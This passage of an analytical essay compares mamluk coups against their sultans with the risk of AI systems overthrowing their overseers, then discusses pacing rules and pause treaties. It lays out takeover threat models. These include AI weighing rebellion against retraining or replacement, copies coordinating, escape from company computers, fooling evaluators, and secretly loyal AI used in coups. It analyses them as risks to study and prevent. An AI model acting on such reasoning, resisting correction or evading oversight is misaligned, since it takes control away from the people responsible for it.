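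A looser definition of overthrow gives a higher count. Guards killed or deposed Abbasid caliphs and Ottoman sultans without ending either dynasty, and several sultans of Delhi had once been slaves. The list also favours dynasties that lasted. If slave soldiers had destroyed a small dynasty after twenty years, Pipes would probably not have considered it important enough to include. Even so, many dynasties armed slaves for generations and kept power.

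Many of these soldiers had little to gain from a revolt. They already had money, status and a secure career, and would have lost them all if a coup failed. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find a similar pattern in modern regimes that began as rebellions. These regimes usually last a very long time. Their leaders had to share power with top commanders during the fighting, and the commanders trusted them to keep sharing it afterwards.

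Pipes contrasts slave soldiers with the household slaves whom rulers in Europe, China and elsewhere used as officials. Some of these officials ran whole governments and a few commanded troops, but they had no force of their own. Their authority came entirely from the ruler's favour, and they almost never threatened their masters. Slave soldiers could stand up to the ruler because they belonged to a corps that would follow its own leaders.

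Rulers can also divide their forces. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* describes the political scientist Erica De Bruin's research on rulers who balance the army with presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside its command. Coups against these rulers are less likely to succeed, but the rival forces may fight each other. The Fatimids, who ruled Egypt before the Ayyubids, mixed Turkish, Berber, Black and Slav troops, and Pipes describes constant turmoil in their army.

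Finally, some subordinates already had the power that a revolt would have given them. In 946 a Black slave and eunuch named Kafur took over the government of Egypt from the Ikhshidid family, who had employed him as a soldier. He left the family's princes on the throne until 966, when he officially became ruler. A historian who counted only violent coups would class those twenty years as loyal service.

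## Could AI systems overthrow the people who control them?

The sultans of Egypt wanted their slave soldiers, the mamluks, to be both dangerous and loyal, and AI developers are trying to do something similar with machines. In *al-Mamluk Takeover*, Reed and Humzah Khan call the mamluk coup of 1250 a medieval case of misalignment and compare the soldiers' years of schooling to the training of an AI model.

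Reed and Khan conclude from the mamluks that subordinates who start out loyal may not stay loyal, and that they can take over without any superhuman ability. In their view, the mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and stay united in a crisis.

The first lesson relies on their claim that the mamluks obeyed perfectly until they struck. But most of al-Salih's mamluks had deserted him before he gained Egypt, and he went on buying more because his free troops had been no better. AI companies also keep giving more work to systems that they know sometimes cheat and disobey, because the systems are useful. A takeover could therefore follow years of visible disloyalty that nobody thought serious enough to act on.

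The essay ends with the point that the mamluks defeated the Mongols and made Cairo one of the richest cities in the medieval world, so the coup arguably did Egypt good. One reader objected that AI would have less reason to look after its subjects, because the mamluks depended on farmers and taxpayers, whereas AI systems that could do all the work themselves wouldn't need people. Another reader expected a long period in which a few powerful people used AI to make life worse for everyone else, well before AI could take over by itself.

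Human guards were most dangerous to a ruler when they held the weapons, the ruler could not do without them, and they could act together. They also needed a reason to rebel and a good chance of winning. AI meets some of these conditions much more easily than others.

### Hundreds of millions of workers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were cleverer than a person. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates, he calculates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and earn money to rent more.

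He asks readers to imagine that many highly skilled people on another planet, all trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find this alarming, even though the attackers could not touch anything on Earth. AI systems would also have human help, because they could pay or persuade people to act for them, and businesses and armies would have their own reasons to connect AI to robots and weapons.

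Karnofsky argues only that AI systems could have the means to do this, and leaves aside why they would want to. His numbers are most convincing for a contest fought through computers, where hundreds of millions of AI programmers would be formidable. But they would all depend on data centres that people own, guard and supply with electricity. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but expects such a large population to find computers that people could not easily shut down. This is the least certain step in his argument, because it depends on how quickly people notice the danger and how willing they are to switch off machines they rely on.

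People could currently switch off any one AI model and tolerate the loss, but that may change. Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If criminals are using AI to find holes in a bank's software, the bank can't switch off the AI that repairs those holes, even if it has begun to distrust that AI. Rulers at war had similar difficulty dismissing guards they distrusted, because they still needed protection.

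An outside enemy can also keep a human general loyal, because he usually loses everything if his country falls. This may not work with AI, because a model could survive the defeat of the country it served if copies of it were running elsewhere.

### What copying changes

Copies of one AI model can coordinate much more easily than separate people can. Suppose a ruler has ten commanders, a coup needs six of them, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least six are disloyal is about 1 in 6,800. If ten copies of one AI model command the regiments instead, and the model has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that all ten are disloyal is 1 in 10. On average, one commander in ten is disloyal in both cases, but the copies are either all loyal or all disloyal.

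This example assumes that the copies behave identically. Real copies receive different instructions and see different information, so they might not all reach the same decision. But they don't need to share a plan from the start. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking tests were supposed to work separately but still found a way to coordinate. Copies can also work much faster than people. A human conspirator may need weeks to sound out a few fellow officers, and each conversation risks exposure.

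People have some advantages over AI that no sultan had over his mamluks. A sultan who suspected a regiment could only watch it, pay it, disperse it or fight it. A developer can test a model with thousands of simulated temptations before giving it any responsibility, examine its internal workings, retrain it if it behaves badly, and stop every copy the company runs. Copying a model can spread a fault to every copy, but it can also spread a correction just as widely.

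These advantages depend on people being able to tell whether the tests and corrections have worked. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* by Gibbs (2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent AI to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult". *'Sock puppets'* by Field (2026) also quotes Hinton's remark that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones.

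Human institutions offer more examples than nature does of the less capable controlling the more capable. Company directors often manage engineers whose work they could not do, and they use auditors, rival experts and contracts to keep control. But these methods work partly because the auditors are roughly as clever as the engineers. They would help less against an AI far more capable than everyone checking it, unless people had a trustworthy AI of similar ability to do the checking.

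### When rebellion would be worthwhile

An AI capable of overthrowing the people who control it would still need a reason to do so. Joe Carlsmith describes the conditions under which an AI would choose to seek power. It must be able to make plans and carry them out, and it must care about what happens in the world far enough into the future. An AI that cares only about delivering a cup of coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a year. The AI must also judge taking over to be better than its alternatives.

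That last comparison depends on how much the AI would gain from success, how bad failure would be, how likely success is, how well it could do without rebelling, and how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to take over. To see how these factors interact, suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and continuing to work for people is worth 0.6.

- If the AI has no objection to lying or violence, it will rebel when its chance of success is above 60 percent.
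- If training has made it reluctant to do such things, and this reluctance subtracts 0.2 from the value of any attempt, it will rebel only above 80 percent.
- If people also make peaceful work more rewarding, so that it is worth 0.9, the AI won't rebel even when it is certain to win, because success is worth only 0.8 after subtracting its reluctance.

The older arguments that AI might take over, by writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, mostly assume an AI that could win easily in many different ways. Carlsmith points out that they depend heavily on this assumption. If success is nearly certain, the risk of failure gives the AI little reason to hold back. If it has many routes to power, it can pick one that doesn't conflict with its reluctance to lie or kill. Even a very small gain is then enough to make it rebel. In the example, an AI with no such reluctance and a 99 percent chance of winning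 would rebel even if peaceful work were worth 0.98.

When a takeover is less likely to succeed, an AI's decision whether to attempt one depends on details of its aims that nobody can yet measure well, so its behaviour is harder to predict. Modest safeguards could be enough to make it cooperate, but people would not know how close it was to stopping. Carlsmith thinks AI systems at this stage could be very useful, because they could help people improve computer security and learn how to control stronger systems before anyone builds them.

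One reader objected that the argument for takeover would also predict that ordinary people try to seize power by force. Nearly everyone lives among people who don't fully share their values, yet few try this, because they can get more through trade and the law. The reader expected AI systems to become wealthy and influential peacefully too, and did not think this would be so bad. But ordinary people have almost no chance of defeating everyone else, so their restraint is weak evidence of how an AI with a 99 percent chance of success would behave. Palace guards are a closer comparison. Many served peacefully for generations while they were well rewarded, and some killed the ruler when he threatened their position.

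AI companies regularly threaten their models' positions by retraining them, restricting them and replacing them with new versions every few months. This would matter only to an AI that cares about its own future or influence. Such an AI would gain little by working peacefully if it expected people to change its aims or retire it soon. Turanshah put the Bahriyya in a similar position when he made loyalty look more dangerous than revolt.

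Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will have aims of this kind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, disagreed about how well AI systems that greatly outnumbered people would treat them, and about how much to conclude from the fact that current systems mostly seem nice. The kindness of current models is some evidence about how their successors will behave, but it is limited because current models have never been in a position to seize power.

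### Christiano's forecast

Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and later led the US government's AI safety institute. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In a statement that Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. That November he gave several forecasts, which are easy to confuse:

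- In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers go ahead at full speed.
- He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.
- Over three years, he put the chance of a takeover near 50 percent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
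- Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes a broader estimate of "maybe 20 percent". This is the chance that within a year misaligned AI will have made normal life impossible for people, whether by killing or enslaving them or through wider damage.

If a takeover required superintelligence, the first two figures would imply that superintelligence, once built, had about a 30 percent chance of taking over within the year. This comparison is rough because the 10 percent figure, unlike the one-in-three figure, allows for developers slowing down.

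Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano, who thinks people will quite likely lose control of AI systems at some point during an intelligence explosion if automating AI research leads to one. He argues that companies might not notice the danger in time, because their ways of assessing risk are immature. Even if they noticed, stopping would in his view have serious drawbacks, because their computer security is so weak that a rival country could steal the models or methods and carry on.

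*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises an imagined takeover that is a much larger version of the Hugging Face break-in. A group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and escapes from the company's computers. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the systems that depend on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was influenced by METR's findings at Anthropic and by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Both are good reasons to expect AI to improve quickly. They are much weaker evidence that AI could seize power, which may require the cooperation of soldiers, while proving theorems does not. Experts disagree widely even about timing. Erdil gives about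 a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

### Steckler's case against a military takeover

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US military company, thinks many AI safety researchers greatly underestimate how hard the last step of an AI takeover would be. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) accepts that recent break-ins by AI agents are serious, but argues that to overthrow a government by force, AI would have to take over the military's weapons, build its own, or persuade the military not to fight.

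The first route is difficult because most weapons need people to operate them. The United States has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Its aircraft, ships and tanks mostly have human crews and no connection to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's military drones mostly have human pilots, and people still have to switch them on or launch them.

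Armed forces could give AI more control in future, but Steckler expects them to do so slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command systems until 2019. The second route, building an arsenal, would require factories and materials as well as designs. The third would require political or military leaders to order a surrender and their troops to obey.

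Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. A plan is less likely to work if several steps must succeed in a row, but the three routes are alternatives, so having more of them makes success more likely. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be about 27 percent. An AI could also combine them, for example by persuading some units to stay in their barracks while it fought others.

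### How the two arguments meet

Steckler's experience exposes a gap in Häggström's scenario. Taking over everything connected to the internet would do enormous damage, but it would not give AI command of crews and aircraft that can operate offline. An army cut off from electricity and communications would eventually run short of fuel and spare parts, but it might still have weeks to attack the data centres.

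In his lectures, Christiano says he expects AI to recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. If a government tried to shut AI down by force, ordinary people and soldiers might not know whether they were watching a rogue AI, or a government or company abusing AI. An AI would then have less need to defeat the army, because most successful coups depend on troops outside the plot standing aside.

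But confusion could also hurt the AI's chances. Soldiers who can't tell which orders are genuine may ignore all of them, or follow the officer standing in front of them. The human plotters who won over armies were usually officers with reputations and friends. An AI without that authority would probably need help from people who had it, so its success would depend partly on how divided those people already were.

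According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano also thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. If it learned from experience much faster than people do, it might overcome the practical difficulties of building weapons sooner than Steckler expects. It would still need time to make things, and large-scale attempts would be hard to hide.

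The two men also have different periods in mind. If superintelligence arrives within a year, people will still run the armed forces, and Steckler's obstacles will be at their strongest. If it arrives in thirty years, armies may have automated many of the jobs that now protect them from a takeover. Steckler would reply that the world would learn about the dangers during those years. The horses and floppy disks are evidence that armies change slowly, but armies did eventually replace them.

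### AI that obeys the wrong people

Steckler's three routes look easier if the plotters are human and already have authority. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use obedient AI to seize power. The AI wouldn't need any ambitions of its own, because it would only have to follow their orders.

Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to run the state, and those people could refuse. AI could remove this protection in three ways:

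- A head of state or company leader could replace people with AI that is loyal only to that leader.
- The leaders of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to them. Such AI might seem to serve the law until its leaders told it to help with a coup.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves, and use its skill at planning, hacking and designing weapons against everyone else.

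Forethought emphasises that plotters would not need to control a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. The risk would remain even if AI companies solved the problem of misaligned aims, since a perfectly obedient AI would be an ideal accomplice. If they didn't solve it, a plotter might seize power with the help of AI that only appeared loyal, then lose that power to the AI.

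The study recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Using different suppliers addresses the problem with the ten identical commanders, because a fault or hidden loyalty in one model would not affect all of them. This works only if the suppliers' models differ. They might share faults if they all learned from similar data or if a single AI helped design them.

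### Rulers who replace their officials

Some governments already hope AI will let them employ fewer officials. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that autocrats want to use AI both to watch their subordinates and to replace them. If this worked, a ruler would no longer have to accept less competent officials in order to get loyal ones.

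Officials may resist an AI system before it overthrows them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and favouring relatives. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Where such systems survive, Gunitsky and Schneier expect the engineers who run them to become "digital praetorians". During a revolt, they could delay a warning or leave a threat out of a report, and the ruler might not notice until it was too late. Russia's leaders seem to know how much they need such people. After many computer specialists fled the country in 2022, the government exempted technology workers from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

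Most autocracies also have to get their best AI from abroad. Rulers used to like foreign guards because the guards had few local friends, but a foreign AI company must obey another government. In June 2026, a US order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut the models off for everyone until the US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, so a ruler who relied on them to do the work of his staff would have suddenly lost access.

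Gunitsky assumes that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, though one prominent researcher told him that it would soon run itself. If that researcher is right, rulers will depend on AI that nobody else can check instead of on engineers. The mamluks gained control of their own recruitment and training after they took power. AI that designs and trains its successors could have similar control while people still believe they are in charge.

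### How growth would affect the balance

Whether such a takeover is possible depends on AI's level of capability. AI can't replace the people who might resist until it can run a government or a military campaign without people. If capability rose over fifty years rather than two, armies and governments would have longer to automate, which could leave fewer soldiers and officials able to resist.

Speed matters more to a human group that wants to keep the best AI to itself. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a scenario in which an intelligence explosion puts one company's AI far ahead of all others, and the company's executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. If AI improved slowly, rivals would have more time to catch up, and employees, courts and voters would have more time to object.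 But a head of state who slowly filled the army with personally loyal AI would not need AI far ahead of everyone else's.

Rapid growth also makes it harder to know when AI has become strong enough to rebel. McMahon and Slantchev found that coups happen in their model when the general knows something about the outside enemy that the ruler doesn't. AI could gain a similar advantage by knowing more about its own abilities. If a company takes three months to test an AI system thoroughly, and the system's chance of defeating its overseers rises from 20 to 25 percent in that time, the test results will still be roughly accurate. If the chance rises from 20 to 90 percent instead, the company will be relying on safeguards it chose when the system had good reason to obey because a rebellion would probably have failed.

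## Should rules limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it grows?

A company could avoid relying on outdated safeguards by stopping before its AI became strong enough to defeat its overseers, or by raising capability slowly enough to update its tests in time. Company safety policies have mostly set limits on capability. In autumn 2026, several company leaders and researchers called for limits on how fast capability grows.

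### Limits on capability

One of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies when a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. For such a model, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, tests of whether users can get round the filters, and protection against theft. These safeguards apply however long the model took to build.

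Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls that each level of capability required. Anthropic now thinks such lists are too rigid for future models, and recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It also says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This flexibility lets a company use better tests as researchers invent them, but gives it more room to argue that its newest model hasn't crossed the threshold.

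Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop training a model that reached a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense for the company to bind itself if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises to delay its most advanced models for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all its close competitors can show their own models are safe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to do so in a close race with careless rivals.

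Laws need something easier to measure than capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to test it and reduce the risks. Regulators can estimate this number from a company's hardware without judging what the model can do. But at the present pace of software improvement, a developer could reach the same capability 15 months later with a tenth of the computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold for it to correspond to the same level of capability.

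In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed. The signatories left open who would decide that scientists agreed.

A month later, researchers at MIRI proposed a treaty to enforce a similar halt. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while leaving today's safe uses of AI alone. A fixed cap on training computation is meant to limit how capable AI becomes. If the coalition raised the cap a little every year, the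 rule would also limit how fast capability grows.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic has one threshold for the automation of AI research. A model would cross it by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also cross it if three things were true:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without major help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it saw before AI gave such help.
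- The automation of research could plausibly account for much of this doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

The doubling refers to results, not researchers' productivity. Suppose better methods and more computing power each triple the effective scale of training in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain.

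On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, the company told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on the overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

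A threshold based on expectations gives an earlier warning than one that requires proof, but it's harder for outsiders to check. Crossing it also triggers few immediate restrictions. An outside expert must then review Anthropic's risk report if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for sabotage, but it has not promised to slow down just because progress has doubled.

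Someone worried about speed might also find the threshold too narrow. In July Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, keeping overall progress at the same rate. The threshold therefore detects acceleration, but not steady growth that is already too fast for society.

### Slowing the whole industry

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that the commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic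 is currently winning that race. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could help it stay ahead.

Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models why a company might refuse to. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that goes faster has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the extra risk of a catastrophe because its rivals would suffer too. The race takes 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project. If one rule bound all three companies and served their joint interests, the race would take 69 months.

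That rule would have to be extremely strict. If the companies cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 25 percent, the race would lengthen from 18 months to only about 22. The delay is small because their stock of chips keeps growing, so slower companies reach each later stage with more computing power. To stretch the race to 69 months, they would have to cut the share to about 0.06 percent.

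On 29 September 2026, six companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord might make the companies' work safer but would not slow them down, because each would still gain as much from going faster.

Governments could limit speed directly, as Chan and colleagues suggest, or limit the computing power that companies devote to research. A limit on research computing is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and examine records of their use. But it controls speed less precisely, because a new method can produce a large gain from little computation.

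### Would pacing work in an explosion?

Smith thinks pacing might work while AI improves steadily but would fail in an intelligence explosion, because safety research would immediately fall behind. Halving the speed of an explosion that packs ten years of progress into six months would help very little, since researchers would still have only one year to do ten years' work.

But the main purpose of pacing, as Smith acknowledges when describing it, is to stop the explosion from starting. If companies or governments limit automated research early enough, there will be no explosion for safety research to keep up with. Smith's objection is much stronger against a plan to start pacing only once an explosion is obvious.

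The software-driven explosion that Chan and colleagues calculated shows how much the starting date matters. Over its 17 months, training efficiency rises less than threefold in the first six and about fiftyfold in the last six. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. Inspectors who relied on such reports might catch the explosion near the start, but later most of it could happen between two reports.

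Paul Christiano wants developers to stop before that point. As Mowshowitz summarises his view, they should pause progress in the algorithms behind the most advanced AI and concentrate on improving their security and their methods for keeping AI's aims under control until both are good enough to continue. He expects slowing down in the middle of an explosion to be "very costly and painful", partly because of the risk of theft.

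Christiano's pause would last until the preparations were complete, so it matters who decides that they are. A company losing money during the pause would have a reason to declare itself ready too soon. Progress in algorithms is also hard to see from outside. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but an important new idea may take up only a few pages of code, so they would need access to the research itself.

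### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed a treaty that would limit both the speed and capability of AI. Its *AI 2040* sets out this proposal, called Plan A, as a detailed story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the timetable, in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve until 2035, pause at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and companies train models only in data centres that inspectors have checked. Companies must also make their research transparent.

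The slow years before 2035 would still bring enormous change. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that in the Plan A scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. They describe the treaty as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, which is consistent with the reply to Smith.

The AI Futures Project rejects a complete and permanent pause, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, and wants research on controlling AI to continue throughout. Pausing at the level of top experts gives researchers very capable systems to study and to use as assistants. During the pause, nobody takes on what Gan calls step hazard, the risk of moving to a more capable, untested system. But people still face what Gan calls state hazard, which here is some danger every month from using AI as capable as top experts. Better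 safety knowledge reduces both hazards.

Plan A should appeal most to people who think research could remove the danger, given enough time. Anyone who believes that superintelligence will be uncontrollable whenever it arrives will think that waiting until 2040 only postpones the danger. If the research had failed by then, the countries would need to extend the pause, even though each might be tired of it or suspicious of the other.

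### How long an agreement could last

Gan argues that a pause becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts, because countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to close the six-month gap, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

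Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats later can move faster. If the follower starts cheating after one year, it would need 8.6 months to catch up with the leader, and after two years it would need 5.7. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the cheating and restart its own research, so it has less time to respond as the pause goes on, even though neither country's AI has visibly improved.

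Whether the countries cooperate depends on how much they value each outcome. In Gan's example, each country values keeping the agreement at 2.5, before subtracting the cost of inspections, and an open race at 1.0. Each values successful cheating at 3.2, but if the other country finds out in time, both go back to racing.

1. Each country complies if a cheat has at least a 32 percent chance of being caught in time. Cheating is then worth no more than 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.
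2. As the time for catching a cheat shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive to keep that chance at 32 percent. They cost each country 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years.
3. At the start, the agreement is worth 2.5 − 0.86 = 1.64 to each country, which is better than racing. After two years it is worth 2.5 − 1.80 = 0.70, so both would rather race.

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it remains worthwhile through month 31.8. The example ends there because a country that began cheating later could not catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. If inspections cost twice as much, the countries would never sign the agreement.

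Gan chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The example also assumes that a country can restart its research immediately after discovering that the other has cheated, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, no agreement is possible unless inspections become cheaper.

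The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's calculation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after it restarts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less to gain from cheating.

So we can't infer much from the exact dates about how long a real treaty would last. The more reliable conclusion is that inspections would have to become faster or cheaper as chips accumulated. This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Gan finds that the countries could extend cooperation to month 25.5 by also agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research, which would make the agreement more valuable to both. They could also remove the cause of the problem by no longer adding chips, but that would leave less computing power for hospitals, businesses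 and other peaceful uses.

### What delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so although he supports delay, he considers it harmful.

A rough calculation shows how many deaths a delay could allow. About 60 million people die every year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. If we count only people alive today, a year's delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

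The philosopher Nick Bostrom studied this trade-off in a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence. He compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He found that getting superintelligence sooner was often worth a high risk of catastrophe, considering only the interests of people alive today. In many of his cases, the best course was to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

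The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, which is far more than enough to justify the pause in the rough calculation. But Gan starts from a very high risk and assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country safely completes the takeoff. If the slower country's AI remains dangerous after that, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

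A country that pauses alone may also lose its lead. In Gan's model, the leader can stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Amodei similarly worries that careful countries could hold back while authoritarian governments end up with the most powerful AI.

One country's safety rule can raise the danger for the whole world. In one of Gan's simulations, the leading country limits the risk its AI may pose in any month. If we ignore the rival, this limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the rival keeps racing, the worldwide chance rises from 80 to 97 percent. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up by building extremely capable, poorly controlled systems of its own.

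Spreading the delay more evenly works better in the model. If the leader devotes 5 percent of its computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent. Governments that adopt limits on their own should therefore be especially careful about rules that take effect only when AI is already very capable.

### Measures that help on either view

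People who disagree about whether level or speed is the main danger can still support many of the same policies.

| Measure | If the main danger is the level of capability | If the main danger is the speed of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside AI companies | They can notice when a model nears a dangerous ability | They can notice when research begins to accelerate |
| Better protection against theft | Fewer people get hold of dangerous models | A leader can slow down with less fear of losing its lead |
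| Ways for countries to check each other's chips | Countries can enforce a ban | Countries can enforce a speed limit |
| Extra safeguards at a capability threshold | Useful however long AI took to get there | Useful only if developers have time to prepare them |
| A speed limit with no final ceiling | Mostly postpones the danger | Addresses the danger directly |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Addresses the danger directly | Gives up benefits that slow development could deliver safely |
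| Building AGI early so that takeoff is slower | Brings the danger closer | Could help if it really does slow the takeoff |

The first three measures should be the easiest to agree on, and they take time to set up. Chan and colleagues also suggest doing automated research on computers isolated from outside networks. This would make it harder for AI to escape or for thieves to steal it, whether progress is fast or slow.

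Publishing AI research is harder to judge. *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests that openness could help people find out which work is dangerous and stop doing it. In Gan's model of racing companies, openness would also slow development. If every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead by going faster, so they would all slow to the pace they would choose together. But published discoveries also reach foreign rivals, so someone who mainly fears what powerful AI can do might want the research shown only to inspectors.
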